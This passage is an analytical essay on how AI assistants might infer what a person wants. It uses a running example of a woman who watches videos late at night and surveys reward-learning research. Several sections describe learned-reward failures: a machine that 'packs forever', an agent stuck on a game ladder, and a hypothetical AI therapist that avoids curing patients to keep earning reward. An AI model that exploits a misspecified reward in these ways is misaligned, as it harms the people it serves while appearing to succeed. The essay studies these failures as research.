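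A realist thinks that Ruth had some value of a before the agency called, so Anna and Ben can't both be right. More evidence might show which of them is closer. For instance, if a nurse won the trust of Ruth's mother, c would rise without any change in v, and Anna and Ben would make different predictions about how Ruth would feel. If something in Ruth's brain fixed the value of a before the call, the realist would be right about this case.

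To an interpretivist, both models describe a real pattern in Ruth's life. Anna and Ben disagree about whether she will accept, so one of them will be wrong, but a single wrong prediction may be due to chance. Her later choices might clearly fit one model better. If they didn't, then on this view there would be no further fact about whether she had wanted her mother to have company or had wanted to provide it herself. Steiner would presumably also ask how Ruth wants others to understand her visits.

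An eliminativist would say that neither model describes anything in Ruth. On this view, she will improvise an answer from what she has said and done before, and perhaps from whether the agency calls the actor a companion for her mother or a replacement for Ruth. Afterwards she may sincerely say she had always felt that way.

Researchers could in principle test part of this disagreement by making the offer to many people like Ruth and varying the wording. If measurements of their brains beforehand predicted their answers regardless of the wording, that would be good evidence for realism about a. If the wording determined most of the answers, it would be hard to argue that a had a value before the offer. Interpretivists and eliminativists could both accept that result, but they would still disagree about whether Ruth cares about her mother. Eliminativism is harder to defend on that question,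 because anyone who assumes that she cares can predict where she will be next Sunday.

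## What could be inferred in place of one real reward?

Anna and Ben can both predict what Ruth will do on Sundays without agreeing about what she wants. But someone who has to help a person often must act before that kind of disagreement is settled.

Nadia watches videos in bed until two in the morning. One Sunday afternoon she tells an AI assistant that she wants to stop and asks for help. She watches videos again that night and every night for the rest of the week. She may want to sleep and keep giving in, or she may want the videos and feel that she shouldn't, or perhaps neither description is true.

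An assistant that doesn't look for Nadia's one true reward function still has to infer something about her, and researchers have proposed several alternatives. Some avoid dividing her into a planner and a reward, while others reintroduce the division under another name.

### A reward that only has to predict

Inferring a reward function can be justified even if the reward isn't real. The function can be a compact model of behaviour that also applies in new settings, and researchers can judge it by its predictions. Rawat and Rust cite field experiments in which a model fitted to the control group accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) inferred what taxi drivers in Pittsburgh cared about in a route, and correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the trips held back for testing.

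A portable reward can help a robot adapt when its body changes. Fu and colleagues (2018) disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after training. The version trained to imitate an expert's behaviour failed completely, but the version with an inferred reward learned a new way to crawl.

However, many rewards that fit the behaviour don't carry over. Rawat and Rust point out that one can always set the reward for an action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. Suppose a woman takes the bus to work on 90 per cent of mornings and cycles on the rest. In the standard model, the probability of an action is proportional to

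exp(reward + value of what follows).

The rewards are ln 0.9 for the bus and ln 0.1 for the bicycle. The value of any situation is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of these rewards, which is ln(0.9 + 0.1) = 0, so future situations add nothing to the value of either choice. The model reproduces her choices exactly. But these rewards, like the greedy planner's, only restate what she does, so the model would still predict that she takes the bus on 90 per cent of mornings if the bus stopped going near her office.

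Economists add assumptions to exclude such rewards. Lee and colleagues (2026) studied people who read fiction in instalments, and assumed that giving up a story is worth exactly 0. This let them separate how much readers enjoy an episode from how much they look forward to later ones. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the model can fit the data perfectly and still predict badly. However, they add that some predictions are the same under every reward that fits, so an economist can rely on those without knowing which reward is right. They also acknowledge that researchers have done little to adapt these methods to people who plan imperfectly.

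With an inferred reward for videos, we might well predict that Nadia would watch less if the app made her wait 30 seconds between them. But an assistant that tried to maximize that reward for her would find her better videos. Rawat and Rust also want to use inferred rewards to measure welfare, which requires more than good predictions.

### Packing for ever

A learned reward can also lead to terrible results when it is almost right. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) considers rewards that mix what a person wants for its own sake with what the person values only as a means to it.

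The example has three states, which we can think of as working, packing and being on holiday. A day at work is worth 0, a day of packing is worth −1, and a day of holiday is worth a large number, M. On each day at work, the person has a small chance, ε, of getting away. If that happens, they have to pack. They can then either keep packing or leave for a day's holiday and return to work.

Let M be 200 and ε be 1 in 100. Someone who takes every chance to get away spends an average of 100 days at work, then one day packing and one on holiday. Their total reward is 199 over 102 days, or about 1.95 a day. The worst policy is to keep packing forever, which gives a reward of −1 a day.

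Although packing is unpleasant, it is a good position to be in. It puts the person 100 days ahead of someone still at work, which is worth 100 × 1.95, or about 195. By the same measure, being on holiday is worth about 198. Now suppose that a machine's learned reward is 98 per cent true reward and 2 per cent this forward-looking value:

packing: 0.98 × (−1) + 0.02 × 195 = 2.92

holiday: 0.98 × 200 + 0.02 × 198 = 199.96

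Work still counts as 0. Taking every holiday now earns (2.92 + 199.96) / 102, or 1.99 a day, while packing for ever earns 2.92 a day. A machine that maximises the learned reward will therefore pack for ever, the worst possible result under the true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, if the holiday is good enough and the chance of getting away is small enough.

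The machine keeps this extra reward, unlike the reward from the potentials described earlier, and collects more every day it spends packing.

People's choices can easily produce this kind of mixture. Someone comparing two short stretches of life will probably prefer one that ends with packing for a trip to one that ends at a desk, because of what comes next. A common method of learning rewards attributes that preference only to what happens within the stretch. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by what comes next, and the comparisons link all the states, the method learns the forward-looking value and none of the true reward.

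Something similar happened in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent with a learned reward played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The theorem covers only the three-state example, though Marklund and colleagues expect the problem wherever the best states are hard to revisit and a useful but unrewarding state is easy to stay in.

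They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It has learned to value sessions in which a patient resists a compulsion for a minute or so. Since cured patients stop coming, it gets more of what it values by repeating these short exercises than by curing anyone. An assistant could fail Nadia in the same way by helping her set a new target every Sunday.

The theorem assumes that the person has a true reward, which makes the difference between means and ends a matter of fact. That difference may be less sharp in people. The rats that pressed a lever for a cue alone may have come to want the cue itself, and Nadia may come to enjoy filling in her sleep diary. But the warning doesn't depend entirely on a true reward, since much the same warning follows from Steiner's version of Goodhart's law, which doesn't assume one.

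### Assembling a utility function by rules

Armstrong, who helped prove that behaviour doesn't determine a reward, has proposed building one. According to the Future of Life Institute's podcast notes, people would supply the assumptions, the definitions and the procedure for combining preferences, and the AI would do most of the inferring.

The AI would start with what Armstrong calls partial preferences, which it would infer from how people judge actions and events they imagine. It would also consider people's preferences about their own preferences.

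Suppose that on Sunday Nadia imagines waking up rested and waking up tired, and favours sleep with a strength of 6. At midnight she imagines one more video and favours it with a strength of 8, but wishes that this pull counted for less. If the procedure multiplies an unwelcome preference by some factor m, sleep scores 6 and the video scores 8m, so sleep wins when m is below 0.75. Her wish shows that m should be below 1, but not whether it should be 0.9 or 0.5. The procedure also needs a rule for comparing strengths she felt in different moods.

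This brings back a reward function, but as a goal for the machine. Armstrong calls it synthesised, not learned, so he needn't claim that Nadia already had it. Interpreting the evidence still raises the older problem, because someone has to decide which of her thoughts express a preference and which are slips.

The main objection is that nobody could check the result. With no real reward to compare it with, a utility function produced by bad rules would look as legitimate as one produced by good rules. Armstrong can reply that the function only needs to be adequate, not perfect, and that people's preferences about their own preferences give them some say in the rules. Nadia, for example, could at least object to a function that treated her midnight wishes as worthless.

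A complete utility function also gives an answer in situations nobody foresaw. This is useful when the assistant has to act, but risky when the answer comes mostly from the rules rather than from anything Nadia has thought about.

### Acting well under several descriptions

An assistant could keep several descriptions of Nadia and look for an action that is tolerable under all of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) develop this idea for reward functions in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They note that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit the evidence and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit.

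*Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) gives an example in which an expert takes a route worth 100 under one reward and 70 under another, and both rewards fit the expert's behaviour well enough. A second route is worth 90 under either reward. A cautious machine takes the second route because it could be worse by only 10, while the expert's route could be worse by 20.

Lazzati and Metelli assume that the observer knows how the person plans. With Nadia, much of the doubt is about how she plans, so the assistant would have to consider planner-reward pairs. Here are invented scores for two of them.

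| What the assistant does | Nadia wants sleep and gives in | Nadia wants videos and feels she shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks videos at night | 10 | 2 |
| Nothing | 1 | 10 |
| Adds a delay that she can cancel | 7 | 8 |

Blocking the videos could be 8 worse than the best action, and doing nothing could be 9 worse. Adding the delay is never the best action, but it is at most 3 worse, so the cautious assistant chooses it.

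This sensible result depends on leaving most pairs out. Suppose we include the reverse of the first pair, in which Nadia wants to be exhausted and is bad at achieving it. Under this pair, blocking scores −10, doing nothing −1 and the delay −7, so the delay could now be 6 worse than the best action. Like the helper with the fridge, the assistant does better by tossing a coin, here between blocking the videos and doing nothing. No one would want an assistant like this, but avoiding it requires a normative assumption that excludes the reversed pair.

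The scores also have to be on a common scale. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that in some problems, every available policy has an infinite worst-case loss if rewards can be any size.

This approach still splits Nadia into a planner and a reward, in several ways at once, and hedges between them. That makes it attractive to someone who thinks no split is the true one, but critics can object that planning for the worst makes an assistant timid. Lazzati and Metelli accept that the best cautious action may still be too risky. They calculate the worst loss that remains, and if it is too high, they recommend collecting more evidence or settling for a weaker guarantee. The obvious evidence is Nadia's own answer, though she may answer differently at midnight.

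### Limits on what someone will do

An observer could try to work out the range of things Nadia might do, rather than choose a goal for her. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives such ranges for AI systems. The paper assumes that the system maximises a known measure of success and has learned the effects of its actions in training, but that the observer doesn't know the system's internal model of the world.

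One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, two patients in five have blood pressure in a certain range. Within that group, B works for everyone and A works for half. The hospital then starts giving all its patients a second drug that puts their blood pressure in that range. Which treatment will the AI choose?

Nobody has seen how the other three patients in five respond at the new blood pressure. Treatment B will work for between 40 and 100 per cent of all patients, and A for between 20 and 80 per cent. B could therefore be anywhere from 40 points worse than A to 80 points better. The AI could believe anything in that range, so the observer can't rule out either choice. If four patients in five had been in the original range, B would work for at least 80 per cent and A for at most 60 per cent. The observer would then know that the AI will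 choose B, whatever it believes about the other patients.

The ranges widen when the observer knows less about the goal. If the AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with at least 90 per cent of the readings that indicate health, it could believe that B is up to 64 points worse. If its idea of health had no known relation to the readings, its behaviour in training would not rule anything out.

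Bellot and colleagues therefore attribute to the system a goal and a planner that maximises expected success, and mainly leave its beliefs open. They can relax their assumptions about the goal and the planner a little, but they can't drop both.

We can also infer a cruder range without assuming a planner or a reward. Suppose Nadia's phone happens to be nearly flat on two nights in five, and on those nights she stops by midnight. If the assistant kept the battery low every night, and this had the same effect on her as an ordinary flat battery, she would stop by midnight on between 40 and 100 per cent of nights. The range is this wide because on the other three nights she might fetch the charger.

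A range of bedtimes doesn't tell the assistant whether to help Nadia sleep, but it can show that an action is safe, or that nobody knows enough to call it safe. People may need to know this even if they disagree about what Nadia wants. Ranges can also reflect uncertainty about new situations. Bellot and colleagues prove that if an AI knows its surroundings have changed and the observer doesn't know how, the observer can't exclude any decision.

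### Norms for an assistant

Coaches and doctors work without a complete theory of what their clients want, relying partly on shared standards for the job. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems should likewise follow norms suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. It argues that learned rewards are suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale, and that outside such tasks, preferences change and depend on context too much to serve as the target.

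The norms for an assistant might include telling users the truth, taking their stated plans seriously and not profiting from habits they want to break. The assistant can infer these norms from what people will accept from an assistant, without finding out whether Nadia really prefers sleep.

A smaller version of the split between planner and reward can still return. If the norm is to help people keep their resolutions, the assistant will treat Nadia's late nights as lapses. This is a normative assumption like the ones Armstrong and Mindermann describe, but people have agreed on it openly, so they can argue about it and change it more easily than they could a programmer's guess about Nadia's mind.

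Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on the norms. For Nadia's assistant, that presumably includes its users and its developer. It might also include the company that makes the videos, which earns more when she stays up. The company may have far more bargaining power than Nadia, and the parties may never agree.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour methods based on what people with different values could all accept, to benefit everyone and limit harm. They don't think every system needs the same norms. A sleep clinic's assistant could be stricter than the one on Nadia's phone, and she could choose between them. But her choice might depend on when she makes it. She might choose the strict one on Sunday and the lenient one at midnight.

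Norms can also fail in cases they weren't made for. Suppose Nadia's father goes into hospital abroad, and she can only video call him at one in the morning. An assistant with a rule against video after midnight would block the call. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues appeal to the ideal of a good assistant, which is broader than a list of rules, and a good assistant would obviously put the call through. But it would have to work out what the rule and Nadia's request were for. It can probably do this without a complete reward function for Nadia, but it still has to make some inferences about her.

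Their paper is broad, and they describe it as a critical review and research agenda rather than a decisive argument for any one claim. The case for norms is strongest where people already have settled expectations of a role. Personal AI assistants are new enough that many of those expectations don't exist yet.

### What the late nights mean to her

Another possibility is to learn more about Nadia's values than a list of preferences can contain. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* argues that researchers have too thin an idea of what values are. It criticizes them for leaving values undefined, based on a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, most of which rely heavily on preferences instead.

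The sample partly explains this result, because it comes from papers that cite at least one of four well-known works. Three of those works mention learning from human preferences or human feedback in their titles, and papers that cite them are more likely than most to use preferences. The finding is therefore good evidence about one influential line of research, but weaker evidence about everyone who works on AI and values.

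The paper borrows a distinction from anthropology between thin and thick descriptions. A thin description of Nadia is that she chose a video over sleep, while a thick one includes what she was doing and what it meant in her life. She may have small children, and the hours after midnight may be the only time when nobody needs her. An assistant that knew this might help her find a free hour at eight in the evening. With only a record of her choices between videos and sleep, it would be unlikely to suggest this, for much the same reason that the man buying windows didn't think to compare coatings.

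The evidence here is what Nadia says and what is known about how people around her live. This description doesn't divide her into a planner and a reward, and it is compatible with the view that people value several things that have no common scale. But a developer who turns the description into scores for a machine to maximise reintroduces a reward.

Critics can object that thick descriptions are hard to check. People confidently explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected, so Nadia's account of her late nights could be wrong too. But the assistant can test her account. If she gets her free hour at eight and still watches videos until two, the account was probably incomplete. The test can't show, though, whether a free evening matters more to her than what she might give up for it.

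### Counting opportunities

Sugden's proposal to measure people's opportunities avoids inferring preferences, so it needs no planner or reward. The evidence is what Nadia is able to choose, which an observer can find out without deciding whether her late nights are mistakes.

Under this standard, an assistant could offer Nadia a lock on her videos, a reminder or an earlier alarm, and leave her free to use any of them. The standard also works fairly well in situations nobody foresaw, because the assistant can keep her options open without predicting what she will want.

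But her request is a problem for it. On Sunday, Nadia wants to have fewer options at midnight. A lock she can't open gives her an extra choice on Sunday and takes one away later. A defender could say that the chance to bind oneself is a valuable opportunity too, but then someone has to decide how much Sunday's opportunity counts against midnight's. That is very close to the dispute about Joe at the mirror and Joe at the counter.

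It is also not obvious how to count options. If the app adds a thousand nearly identical videos, Nadia has a thousand more options but hardly any more freedom. A useful measure has to give more weight to options that differ in ways that matter, and it is hard to say which differences matter without referring to what people care about.

### One o'clock on Monday night

Suppose that Nadia agrees to a lock on Sunday. At one o'clock on Monday night, she tells the assistant to remove it.

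| What the assistant relies on | Evidence | What it does about the lock |
|---|---|---|
| A reward that predicts her choices | Her past nights | Removes it, if it serves that reward |
| A utility function assembled by rules | Her judgements of imagined situations | Depends on the weight the rules give to midnight |
| Several planner-reward pairs | Her behaviour, and a decision about which pairs to exclude | Probably removes it after a delay |
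| A range of predictions | What she did on similar nights | Nothing by itself, though it can forecast her bedtime |
| Norms for assistants | What people have agreed to accept | Keeps it only if the norms let people bind themselves in advance |
| A thick description | Her account of the habit, and her circumstances | Asks what has happened tonight |
| Her opportunities | What she is able to choose | Removes it, unless the chance to bind herself counts for more |

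More observation could narrow the forecast of her bedtime or show that a ten-minute delay is usually enough to send her to sleep. But it wouldn't settle whether the assistant should obey the instruction she gave on Sunday or the one she is giving now.

The assistant could have asked her on Sunday what to do if this happened. If she said "ignore me", an assistant that follows agreed norms might treat that instruction as binding, like a friend who had promised to keep her car keys until morning. An assistant that relies only on her behaviour has no particular reason to do so, because her request to remove the lock is also behaviour.
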